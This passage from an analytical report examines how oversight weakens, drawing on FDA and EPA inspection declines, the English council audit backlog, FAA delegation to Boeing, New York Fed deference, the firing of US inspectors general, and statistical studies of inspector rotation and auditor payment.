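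The cuts can explain only part of the drop. A 17% fall to 1,140 implies about 1,370 inspections in 2024, so more than half of the decline from 1,700 came before the cuts. Perrone attributes that earlier decline to retirements and departures that started in the pandemic, and to a food inspection force of a little over 420 with 10% to 15% of its posts chronically empty. In 2025 the agency then cut more than half of the staff who booked travel, and inspectors had to arrange most of their own flights and hotels.

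### When enforcement falls faster than staff

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces US pollution law. Its inspector general, an independent auditor inside the agency, compared fiscal years 2007 and 2018 in *EPA's Compliance Monitoring Activities, Enforcement Actions, and Enforcement Results Generally Declined* (2020). LexBlog's *EPA Inspector General Finds Declining Enforcement and Compliance Resources and Outcomes* (2020) presents these results alongside the inspector general's funding and staffing figures, which start a year earlier.

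| Measure | Change to fiscal year 2018 |
|---|---|
| Enforcement funding | −18% |
| Enforcement staff | −21% |
| Inspections | −33% |
| Enforcement actions begun | −52% |
| Enforcement actions concluded | −51% |
| Actions that required the polluter to fix the problem | −58% |

If each employee had been as productive in 2018 as in 2007, the loss of staff would have reduced inspections and enforcement actions by about 21% each. Inspections actually fell by about 33%, which is a fall of about 15% per employee (0.67/0.79 = 0.85). New enforcement actions fell by about 52%, or about 28% per inspection (0.48/0.67 = 0.72). The staff comparison is slightly off because it starts in a different year, and some cases begin without an inspection, but these problems are unlikely to change the results much.

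Staff losses probably also explain part of the fall in inspections per employee. According to an EPA OIG podcast (2021), the EPA had lost 675 enforcement posts, and many of the remaining inspectors had taken on extra duties, such as preparing cases, that left them less time for inspections. An agency that loses a fifth of its staff can lose more than a fifth of its inspections if its other work does not shrink.

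That does not explain why each inspection led to fewer cases. A follow-up report, EPA OIG's *Resource Constraints, Leadership Decisions, and Workforce Culture Led to a Decline* (2021), names two other causes in its title. According to Bloomberg Government's *Funding Cuts Caused EPA Enforcement to Plummet, Watchdog Says* (2021), leaders had chosen to pursue the cases they considered most serious. *EPA Watchdog Audits Cite Enforcement Falloff in Recent Years*, in the construction trade magazine ENR, adds that from 2017 the agency prioritized helping companies comply over enforcement. Companies may also have been breaking the law less often, which would reduce the number of cases without any decay in oversight.

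The 2017 policy came too late to be the main cause of the whole decline, which Bloomberg Government describes as spanning several administrations. ENR's *Watchdog Says EPA Fell Short on Key 10-Year Enforcement Measures* reports that inspections rose from 2007 to 2010 and then halved by 2018. Combined with the 33% fall since 2007, this implies that the 2010 figure was about a third higher than the 2007 one, so the decline is much steeper when measured from 2010.

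Concentrating on serious cases could be a good use of a smaller staff if those cases achieved more. The value of the work that polluters had to carry out offers little evidence that they did. It fell from a peak of $21 billion in 2011 to $3.1 billion in 2018, the lowest of the period. But dollar totals depend heavily on a few cases. According to EHS Daily Advisor, the Volkswagen settlement made up 80% of the 2017 total but only 2 of the 1,394 actions. The number of actions is steadier, but an action against Volkswagen counts the same as one against a small factory.

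The EPA objected that the inspector general had left out better results from 2019. His comparison ends in 2018, so it cannot show whether the improvement lasted.

### How English council audits fell behind

Nearly 500 councils, police and fire authorities and other local bodies in England must publish audited accounts every year. Until 2015 a public body, the Audit Commission, appointed their auditors, set the fees and oversaw the work. The government then abolished it and left the audits to private firms under contract. Fees fell over the same decade.

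In 2020 Sir Tony Redmond, who reviewed the local audit system for ministers, reported that 40% of audits for 2018/19 had missed their deadline. He thought fees were too low for auditors to do the job properly, and he recommended a new body to oversee local audit. For 2022/23, only 1% of local bodies published audited accounts by the original deadline, according to the government's *Addressing the local audit backlog in England* (2026). The accountants' institute, ICAEW, reported in *More local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions* (2026) that the backlog reached almost 1,000 audits.

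This sequence fits the idea that cheap contracts and the loss of a central overseer weakened the system. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because the abolition, the lower fees and growing demands on auditors overlapped. They also affected every council in England at once, so no group kept the old arrangements for comparison.

### Clearing the backlog by deadline

In autumn 2024 the government set a series of cut-off dates by which every local body had to publish its accounts with an auditor's opinion, apart from a few exemptions. An auditor who had not finished by then would usually issue a disclaimed opinion, a statement that the auditor could not get enough evidence to give an opinion. The audit then counted as done. The results so far are:

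| Accounts | Cut-off date | Bodies that published on time | Disclaimed opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 and earlier | 13 December 2024 | 84% | 205 of 467 (44%) |
| 2023/24 | 28 February 2025 | 87% | 217 of 459 (47%) |
| 2024/25 | 27 February 2026 | 91% | 188 of 457 (41%) |

The figure of 205 disclaimed opinions covers 2022/23 alone and comes from the Local Government Association, which represents councils. The later figures come from PSAA, the company that appoints auditors for most local bodies, and leave out two disclaimed opinions a year that were unrelated to the cut-off.

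The punctuality of local audit went from near collapse to near normal in about three years, but bodies that published on time often did so without real assurance from their auditors. By February 2026 auditors had given a clean opinion on the 2024/25 accounts of only 183 bodies, or 40%. The new deadlines are also generous. The cut-off for 2024/25 came almost eleven months after the financial year ended, so comparing the 91% with the 1% that met the original deadline for 2022/23 is misleading.

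The share of disclaimed opinions for 2024/25 will probably rise, because 36 opinions were still outstanding in February 2026 and late opinions have tended to be disclaimed. For 2023/24, auditors delivered 31 opinions in the year after the cut-off and disclaimed 26 of them, bringing that year's total of disclaimed opinions to 243, or 53%. If they disclaim the same proportion of the 36 outstanding opinions, the total for 2024/25 will rise by about 30 to around 218, or 48%, which would still be a lower share than for 2023/24.

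Some accounts are much further behind. PSAA counted 16 opinions still missing at 6 bodies for years between 2018/19 and 2022/23. The government's lists of late bodies include Lindsey Marsh Drainage Board at all three cut-offs, each time with no appointed auditor. A deadline cannot produce an audit for a body that has no auditor, though a small drainage board may matter little.

### The cost in assurance

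A disclaimed opinion makes the next audit harder. A council's year-end balance depends on its opening balance, so if nobody has checked the opening figures, the auditor cannot vouch for the closing ones by checking only the year's changes. The Local Government Association explains that auditors must also rebuild assurance over the earlier years, and that the amount of work depends on how much they had done before the disclaimer.

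Ministers openly accepted this consequence. In December 2025 McGovern (2025), the local government minister, told Parliament that the reset "has meant many disclaimed audit opinions" and that the government had predicted this. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, was less satisfied, saying in Civil Service World's *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts again* that the plans had so far increased the number of disclaimed opinions. EY's *From reset to recovery* says that the cut-offs cleared the backlog "by design, at the cost of assurance". EY earns fees from council audits, so it has an interest in more audit work, but the figures support its claim.

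The cut-offs seem defensible as a one-off measure, provided that auditors go back to giving assurance. If auditors had finished every old audit first, they would have spent years on accounts that few people still needed while the newer ones went out of date. A disclaimed opinion is also more honest than a clean opinion after a hurried audit, because readers can see that nobody has properly checked the accounts.

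Assurance is returning slowly so far. McGovern (2026), in *Outcomes of the 27 February 2026 local audit backstop*, reported that 9% of published opinions had moved from disclaimed to qualified, meaning that the auditor could vouch for the accounts apart from stated exceptions. Almost 3%, or about a dozen bodies, had moved to a clean opinion. At a dozen a year, it would take more than fifteen years to clear the 188 that remain. The pace should pick up as qualified opinions become clean ones, but auditors will also have less time, because the cut-off for 2026/27 is 30 November 2027, eight months after the year ends.

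McGovern put the share of disclaimed opinions at about 45%, compared with PSAA's 41%. She seems to have counted only delivered opinions, while PSAA counted all those due. Neither figure is wrong, but PSAA's method gives a lower share when more audits are late.

The gaps have also spread to the national accounts, which combine the finances of more than 10,000 public bodies. In June 2026 the National Audit Office (NAO) disclaimed them for the third year in a row. It gave Parliament "no assurance" on the statements and blamed the backlogs in English council accounts and audits (*Whole of Government Accounts 2024-25*, NAO, 2026). Councils had sent in more data than in recent years, but 280 of their submissions were unaudited or disclaimed, according to the NAO's announcement. *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts for third year* (Dunton, 2026) reports that just 5% of English councils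 had submitted audited accounts on time.

The government has legislated for a Local Audit Office as part of its plan to restore normal assurance. The office is close to what Redmond recommended in 2020 and partly replaces what the country gave up in 2015. It will start work while many auditors are still trying to establish what councils owned several years ago.

### Did the missed inspections do harm?

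In July 2026 a producer recalled salad products across the United States after an outbreak of cyclospora, a parasite that causes diarrhoea. The FDA traced the outbreak to iceberg lettuce from a farm in Guanajuato, Mexico. According to Perrone, FDA inspectors had not been there since 2019, and they arrived about a month after the recall.

The evidence does not show that the missing inspections caused the outbreak. The FDA retracted a positive test result for the parasite in lettuce from the same company, sampled at the border, and Mexican authorities say they found no positive samples at the farm. The FDA remains confident that the farm was the source. Even if it was, an inspector who visited in 2023 could have found nothing wrong, because the contamination may have come later. The slow response is easier to criticise. Frank Yiannas, formerly the FDA's top food safety official, said that conditions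 on farms change quickly and that inspectors should have got there sooner.

The official auditors are careful about linking weaker oversight to harm. The EPA's inspector general wrote only that weaker enforcement "may expose" people to undetected pollution. GAO found that the FDA had no goals or measures to show whether its food inspections keep food safe. Companies had announced more than 480 food recalls in fiscal year 2026 by early September, more than in four of the previous five years. That could mean that food is more dangerous or that companies are finding more problems.

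Inspection results can mislead in the same way. In fiscal year 2021, 30% of FDA drug inspections found problems serious enough for official action, compared with 13% in 2019. The FDA was making few routine visits in 2021, so a larger share of its inspections went to factories it already suspected, and the rate could rise without factories getting worse. It also made far fewer inspections overall, so the number of factories found to have such problems fell from about 217 to about 110. If factories were in the same condition in both years, about 100 with serious problems went undetected in 2021 that inspectors would have caught in 2019. The inspection records do not show how many of those factories harmed patients.

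The FDA's pause in inspections during the pandemic might help show how a missed inspection affects the quality of a factory's products. Factories that the FDA had planned to inspect in February 2020 probably differed little from those it had planned to inspect in April, except that the April group missed their inspections. A researcher with the planned dates could compare recalls and defect reports from the two groups over the following years.

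## Inquiries into overseers that were sidelined

Inspection records rarely show sidelining, but US inquiries and court cases have described several ways an overseer can lose its influence. The aviation regulator handed much of its checking to the manufacturer, bank examiners in New York hesitated to challenge the banks, and a president dismissed the internal watchdogs of most government departments.

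### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new airliner before it can carry passengers. For decades it has let manufacturers' employees do part of the approval work on its behalf. There is a good case for this, since the manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA has too few engineers of its own. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

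Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at Boeing, and they reported to the FAA. In 2009 it gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization, which let Boeing choose and manage the employees who acted for the FAA. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit, and an FAA office of around 45 oversaw them, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

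The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both crashes, flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 it extended the software to lower speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far.

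The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's February 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. Yet the audit found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, which means the process itself allowed the regulator to lose track of a critical system.

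### Withheld information and overruled engineers

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that four Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew about a 2012 simulator test of MCAS, and that none of them told the agency. In that test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds.

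In 2017 Boeing also learned that an alert meant to show a disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing told the FAA only after the first crash.

It is harder to say how much of this was deliberate. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud the following year. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers kept the changes to MCAS from him, and if so, he did not fully understand the system he was explaining to the FAA.

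The committee also described two disputes in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists. More than a dozen specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart. Specialists also objected when Boeing removed some lightning protection from the wings of the 787. These disputes are evidence of whose view prevailed inside the FAA, but neither concerned MCAS, and neither design choice caused the two crashes.

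Democratic staff wrote the House report, but the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, heard similar complaints from whistleblowers. Its staff concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the MAX was awaiting permission to fly again. If so, the FAA deferred to Boeing even under worldwide scrutiny. The staff also said that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review.

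Before the first crash, insiders could have seen several signs of trouble:

- Boeing had the 2012 simulator result.
- In 2015 the department's inspector general reported that the FAA had no sound way of deciding how many staff it needed to oversee companies with delegated authority.
- In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.
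- FAA specialists had objected to the rudder cable design and lost.

Only the simulator result concerned MCAS. The others suggested that the checking had become unreliable, but not which fault it would miss. A timeline by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2020) confirms that Boeing, the FAA and the inspector general were all identifying problems while the FAA was certifying the MAX. Congress nevertheless passed a law in October 2018 that pushed the FAA to delegate more, and the first crash came 24 days after the president signed it.

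### After the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 addressed many of these findings. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it at a large aircraft manufacturer and assign that person an FAA adviser. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and supervisors who interfere with employees acting for the FAA face penalties. The FAA cannot delegate approval of certain critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

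The law did not change who pays the delegated staff. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the law reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit, giving managers fewer chances to interfere. But managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings, and some employees still hesitated to report safety concerns.

The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and the FAA accepted them all. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported that the office thought much work remained. The inspector general was also unsure whether the FAA's structure could identify the next serious risk at Boeing.

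In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed Boeing, but it also found that the FAA's surveillance had failed to deal with repeated defects in the factory. This was a production failure, so it provides little evidence about whether the new rules for certifying designs work. It suggests that Congress had reformed design certification, which failed in 2018, but left production oversight weak.

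In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing sign off individual MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it gave back part of that power, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. If the two groups check similar aircraft and FAA inspectors consistently find more faults, the difference would be a rough measure of how many faults are missed when Boeing does the inspecting.

### Deference at the New York Fed

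The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest US banks and had examiners stationed inside them before the 2008 financial crisis. Unlike Boeing's delegated staff, these examiners worked for the regulator and had legal powers to demand information, but they still failed to stop the banks from taking dangerous risks.

In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the Fed had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. Dudley gave him unlimited access, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). Beim interviewed about two dozen people and found a culture of excessive deference to banks and fear of internal disagreement. Examiners hesitated to contradict their bosses, and the search for consensus weakened their findings. Some supervisors thought that avoiding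 confrontation would make banks more willing to share information. One employee told Beim that he had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

Requiring consensus can weaken findings even if each manager passes on most of them unchanged. If findings have to pass four managers, and each manager has an independent 20% chance of softening a given finding, only 41% (0.8⁴) would reach the bank intact.

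This is closer to the fear of criticism in Leaver's model than to a bargain with the industry, because nobody had to promise the examiners anything. But Beim's evidence is weaker because he interviewed staff after the crisis, when they had reason to blame the institution's culture for mistakes that were partly their own. His interviews suggest that insiders had noticed the deference beforehand, but Boeing's 2016 survey is better evidence of a warning because employees answered it before anything had gone wrong.

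Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up and encouraging them to do so. In 2011 the New York Fed reorganised its supervision and brought in more outside specialists. One of them, the lawyer Carmen Segarra, joined its team at Goldman Sachs that autumn. The New York Fed dismissed her seven months later. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest, while the New York Fed said it had dismissed her for poor performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds in 2014, so no trial established which account was right.

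Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. In one, after examiners had asked Goldman about a deal that troubled them, a colleague suggested reassuring the bank that their questions were not a criticism. The colleague also worried that Goldman might disclose less in future. The recordings cover one team at one bank, and Segarra was in dispute with her employer, but they are a rare direct record of deference, made more than two years after Beim's review. Evaluators who now work inside AI developers could have the same worry about companies disclosing less, since they too need the company's cooperation.

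In 2014 the Federal Reserve Board's inspector general examined why supervisors had missed the risks in a JPMorgan Chase trading unit that lost more than $6 billion in 2012. New York Fed staff had identified risks there and planned examinations in 2008 and 2010, but never carried them out. The inspector general pointed to weak planning and competing priorities, and found that the New York Fed had lost knowledge of the unit through staff turnover and a 2011 reorganisation. The reorganisation was meant to strengthen supervision, but it seems to have made this gap worse.

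The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 looks more like a case of deference. The San Francisco Fed supervised the bank, so we can't tell from its failure whether the New York Fed's reforms worked. By the Federal Reserve's own account, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, and supervisors had been slow to escalate them. Supervisors were reasonably good at finding problems but poor at getting them corrected, although they also underestimated some of the bank's weaknesses.

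### The dismissal of the inspectors general

Inspectors general, like the one at the EPA, report to Congress as well as to the head of their department. Congress created the role after Watergate. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 of them. All 17 got the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and only two Cabinet departments kept their inspectors general (AM 920 The Answer, *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*).

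The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each dismissal of an inspector general. Congress tightened the law in 2022 because Trump had dismissed inspectors general in 2020 and told lawmakers only that he had lost confidence in them, according to The Washington Times (2025). Anyone in these offices could therefore see that more dismissals might follow, and that the new rule could delay a dismissal but not prevent it.

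Eight of the dismissed officials sued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* reports that in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that the president had almost certainly broken the law, but refused to reinstate the officials. She reasoned that he could give Congress the required notice and lawfully remove them a month later, so they had not shown the irreparable harm that reinstatement requires. She put off deciding whether they were entitled to other remedies, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare requests for a final judgment.

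The government's main defence rests on Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president. Government lawyers argued that limits on removing these officials interfere with his authority to dismiss people who exercise that power, as Government Executive (2025) reported. On this view, voters can hold a president responsible for the executive branch only if he controls who works in it, and an official he cannot remove is accountable to nobody. Florida filed a brief supporting the government, as did Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation. The argument could apply well beyond watchdogs. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026), the government relied on Article II to defend dismissing a career prosecutor whom the law protected from removal without cause.

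The White House also complained about the dismissed officials' conduct, calling them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". But the emails contained no such charge against any of them, and the notice rule exists so that Congress can test charges like that.

Critics reply that the rule takes no power from the president, since he can still dismiss an inspector general after 30 days and only has to explain himself to the legislature that funds these offices. They seem right that the burden is light, but this also means the rule gives little protection. An inspector general whom the president wants to remove will keep the job only if Congress objects strongly enough to change his mind within those 30 days.

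### The fight over the watchdogs' council

The inspectors general share a council, CIGIE, which trains their staff, sets standards and reviews their work. Its funding looked fairly safe, since only $1.85 million of the $22.5 million it requested in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* was to come directly from Congress. Most of the rest would come from charges on its 72 member offices.

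But the White House budget office still had to release the money, and in autumn 2025 it declined. A spokesperson accused inspectors general of becoming "corrupt, partisan", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council*. The council's website went offline. The Hill's *Collins, Grassley call on White House budget office to unfreeze oversight funding* reported that the council warned Congress it would furlough 25 permanent employees and stop work that the law required.

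Two senators from the president's party, Collins and Grassley, wrote to the budget director demanding an explanation. The budget office then released money in instalments. OpenOMB's *Inspectors General Council Fund* lists about $4.3 million to last until the end of January 2026, and a later OpenOMB record adds $3.1 million for the second quarter. By April the administration had backed down under pressure from Senate Republicans, according to Government Executive (2026). Sabatier's theory predicts something like this, because a small, attentive group stepped in when most of the public had probably never heard of the council.

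The truce ended in July 2026, when Comer (2026), in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725*, proposed abolishing the council and giving its work to the budget office that had withheld its money. Supporters of the bill had some evidence for their position. *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that GAO had found the council often missed requirements when it investigated complaints against inspectors general. In a letter that the Project On Government Oversight (2026) published, former inspectors general accepted that the system could improve but urged Congress to reject the bill.

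GAO's finding is a much stronger reason to fix how the council handles complaints than to put the budget office in charge, because inspectors general audit the administration that the office serves. A House committee approved the bill, but the full House had not scheduled a vote by late September, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026).

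### What the remaining offices produce

The offices still exist, and many have new leaders. In January 2026 the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal workforce, counted 22 removals and found more than half of the posts vacant (*Statement on one-year anniversary of mass firings of inspectors general*). Some of those vacancies may soon be filled, as Senate committees took up six more nominees in one week around the start of December, according to *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026), a report on Bureaucracy Times, a small news site.

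An inspector general's office can have a leader in place and still lack independence or access. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* reports that eleven current and former employees told NOTUS that some new inspectors general had promoted the president and his appointees. Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* recounts that the inspector general for Homeland Security, who kept his post through the January 2025 dismissals, told Congress in March 2026 that his department's "intransigence" was impeding a criminal investigation.

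*Oversight diminished* (Partnership for Public Service, 2026) has the best figures on output. In the six months to March 2026, the average Cabinet department's inspector general issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than in 2020–2024. By the end of May, the average office had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024.

The Partnership attributes the fall in output mainly to the administration's treatment of these offices, but a government shutdown could also account for a good part of it. The shutdown lasted 43 of the period's 182 days, in October and November 2025. If every office had stopped work and never caught up, the shutdown alone could have cut output by about 24%. Some offices probably kept working, so the actual effect was likely smaller.

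Staff losses probably explain some of the rest of the decline. The three offices that lost the largest shares of their staff (25% to 31%), at the Treasury, Education and Housing departments, also had the steepest falls in investigative reports (54% to 59%). Figures for a period without a long shutdown would be much more informative.

Counts of reports also would not reveal the most worrying possibility, that an inspector general who wanted to protect the administration could publish as many audits as before but choose harmless subjects. To detect this, someone would have to compare what the offices examined before and after the change of leadership, and how often departments acted on their recommendations.

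### The regimes that nobody investigated

The Boeing and New York Fed inquiries began because something had gone badly wrong. Investigators looked for features that might explain the failures, and found delegation in the Boeing case and deference in the New York Fed case. Oversight regimes with the same features but no disaster rarely prompt an inquiry, so nobody knows how common they are.

This can change the conclusion completely. Imagine 1,000 oversight regimes, ten of which end in disaster. Inquiries into those ten find that eight of the overseers were deferential. That sounds like strong evidence against deference, but it depends on how many of the other 990 were deferential too:

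| | If deference is common | If deference is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Deferential regimes | 800 | 200 |
| Disasters among them | 8 (1%) | 8 (4%) |
| Other regimes | 200 | 800 |
| Disasters among them | 2 (1%) | 2 (0.25%) |

The ten inquiry reports would be identical whether deference is common, in which case it makes no difference to the risk, or rare, in which case deferential regimes fail 16 times as often as the others.

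An observer in early 2018 could reasonably have called the FAA's delegation of authority to companies a success. No passenger died in an accident on a US airline between February 2009 and April 2018, and for nearly all of that time Boeing's unit had the delegated authority that inquiries later criticised. The FAA has also delegated authority to dozens of other companies, most of which have never had a disaster like the 737 MAX crashes.

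Warnings are also hard to interpret, because investigators search the files after a disaster for people who were worried, and in a large organisation they will usually find some. A survey found that 39% of Boeing's delegated staff perceived undue pressure, but without the same survey at other manufacturers it is hard to tell whether Boeing was unusual. A fair test would require counting the warnings at organisations where nothing went wrong, including those under oversight regimes that have lasted.

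Inquiries are better at showing how a failure happened than how often such failures happen. The House investigators identified particular people who kept the 2012 simulator result from the FAA. Their finding shows that delegation can cut a regulator off from what its own representatives know, however many other companies behave well. But how far a regulator should go to avoid that risk depends on how often it happens, which a single case cannot establish.

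The dismissals of inspectors general are a partial exception, because they attracted attention before any disaster. Researchers can follow the affected departments from the start and record the results, good or bad. But the comparison group is very small. Only two Cabinet departments, Justice and Homeland Security, kept their inspectors general in January 2025, and Homeland Security's office has since had three funding lapses and a dispute over access.

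## What statistical studies show about inspectors and auditors

Unlike inquiries, statistical studies include sites where nothing went wrong. But the inspectors in these studies were not randomly assigned, and some studies ruled out other differences between inspections much better than others.

### New inspectors in Florida restaurants

Florida inspects restaurants without notice, usually once or twice a year. The same inspector tends to come three or four times before another takes over. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) analysed 426,831 of these visits by 358 inspectors to 60,976 restaurants between 2003 and 2010. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported an average of 9.36 violations, 27% more than the 7.38 reported by returning inspectors.

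Most of the change happens after a single visit. When a new inspector takes over a restaurant that her predecessor visited four times, she reports 0.29 fewer critical violations on her second visit than on her first, a drop equal to about 18% of the average. Between her second and third visits, the count falls by only 0.013.

The violation count jumps again when the next inspector arrives. Since a change of inspector doesn't make a kitchen dirtier, the first drop may not be explained only by the restaurant fixing what the previous inspector found.

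The gap does not seem to come from managers sending new inspectors to dirty restaurants. Jin and Lee found that assignments depended mostly on where inspectors lived. The gap also remained when they looked only at changes of inspector that followed retirements and new hires in the area, which no single restaurant could influence.

Jin and Lee also rejected capture as an explanation. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, the average fine was $861, and a separate office set the amount, so a restaurant had little to gain from a friendly inspector. They add that a restaurant willing to pay a bribe would offer it on the first visit. This last argument is less convincing, because trust can take time to build, as it does in the models of repeated dealings. But a bargain that developed slowly would not produce a drop that comes almost entirely after one visit.

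New inspectors may also find more violations because restaurants learn what their previous inspector cared about. If she was strict about bathrooms and relaxed about food temperatures, the owner will have cleaned the bathrooms, and a successor who checks temperatures will find plenty to report. Jin and Lee estimated how strict each inspector was in each of three categories of violation and adjusted for the difference between the new inspector and her predecessor. New inspectors still reported 17.5% more critical violations than a returning inspector on a second visit, 14.6% more risk factors (the middle category), and 12.7% more non-critical violations.

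Jin and Lee attribute this remaining gap to closer attention on a first visit. They did not measure attention, but inferred its role by ruling out other explanations. The gap was largest among critical violations. If new inspectors were simply fussier, it would probably have been largest among minor ones.

The abstract of Jin and Lee's October 2014 draft gave only the adjusted range, 12.7% to 17.5%. Their 2018 revision led with the raw 27% and rounded the adjusted range to 13–18%, which they kept in the published article. The adjusted estimate hardly changed, but quoting 27% as the effect of changing inspectors overstates it by at least half.

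### Repeat visits and product recalls

A lower violation count can mean a cleaner site or a less careful inspector. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) used product recalls instead of violation counts. Ball called recalls "hard to manipulate" in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*. The data cover 4,767 FDA inspections of medical device plants over seven years and 2,863 recalls.

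The risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. Inspection results predicted later recalls well on an investigator's first visit but became unreliable as the same investigator kept returning, which is close to direct evidence that investigators detected less on repeat visits.

The figure for third visits is based on fairly few cases. The appendix by Ball and colleagues lists only 171 third visits, compared with 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits.

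The main rival explanation is that the FDA sends the same investigator back to troublesome plants. Ball and colleagues controlled for each plant's recent recalls and the riskiness of its devices, and the result held when they included only routine inspections. A plant's recent recalls did not predict how often the same investigator had been there. However, plants whose devices needed the strictest form of FDA approval got more repeat visits from the same investigator, so some of the extra risk may come from the products. Recalls are also an imperfect measure, since a careful company may issue more of them.

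INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) reports an estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel. That would be very cheap, but the estimate assumes repeat visits by the same investigator caused the additional recalls.

### Who audits, and who pays

Private auditors depend on clients, as the auditors under the Illinois law will, whereas government inspectors receive a salary whatever they find. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines 16,795 audits that one large firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. The firm checks for child labour, blocked fire exits, unpaid wages and other breaches of the codes that multinational brands impose on suppliers. Its audits recorded an average of 6.5 violations each, and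 the study compares audits of the same factory.

| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | −4% |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | −8% |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more course | +2% |
| All-female team instead of all-male | +6% |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | +7% |

Factories improve over successive audits, or at least learn to look better, and auditors found 2.8 fewer violations in a fourth audit than in a first. Short and colleagues accounted for this, so the 4% is in addition to that change. In interviews, the firm said it chose teams by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which makes it less likely that it deliberately sent lenient auditors back to particular factories.

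The 4% is much smaller than the gap in Florida. One likely reason is that most of these audits had two or more auditors, so a returning auditor often worked beside somebody who had never seen the factory.

The result on payment is harder to interpret. Brands nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that they did not base this on a factory's record. But a brand that cares little about working conditions might both make its suppliers pay and show the auditors that it would welcome a short report. Short and colleagues controlled for the country where each brand had its headquarters, but not for the individual brand, so the 8% could partly reflect brands' indifference rather than who paid. Only an experiment that assigns the payer at random could rule that out.

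### Two supervisors for the same bank

Most US banks have state charters, and since a 1994 law, state and federal regulators have taken turns examining many of them at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months. A bank cannot choose the timing of these examinations. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this schedule to compare how the two regulators apply the same rules to the same bank. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010.

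Each examination ends in a rating of the bank's overall condition. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors partly reversed this by raising them more often. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, which depends most on the examiner's judgement. Because the schedule was fixed, federal examiners are very unlikely to have visited banks in worse shape merely by chance.

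State and federal supervisors were at work in the same years, so the basic comparison between them is not evidence of decay. Two further results in the 2013 version by Agarwal and colleagues are more relevant to how oversight weakens. State supervisors were more lenient, relative to federal ones, when the local economy was doing badly, which is when banks were most likely to be in trouble. Local unemployment explained more of the difference than any other factor tested.

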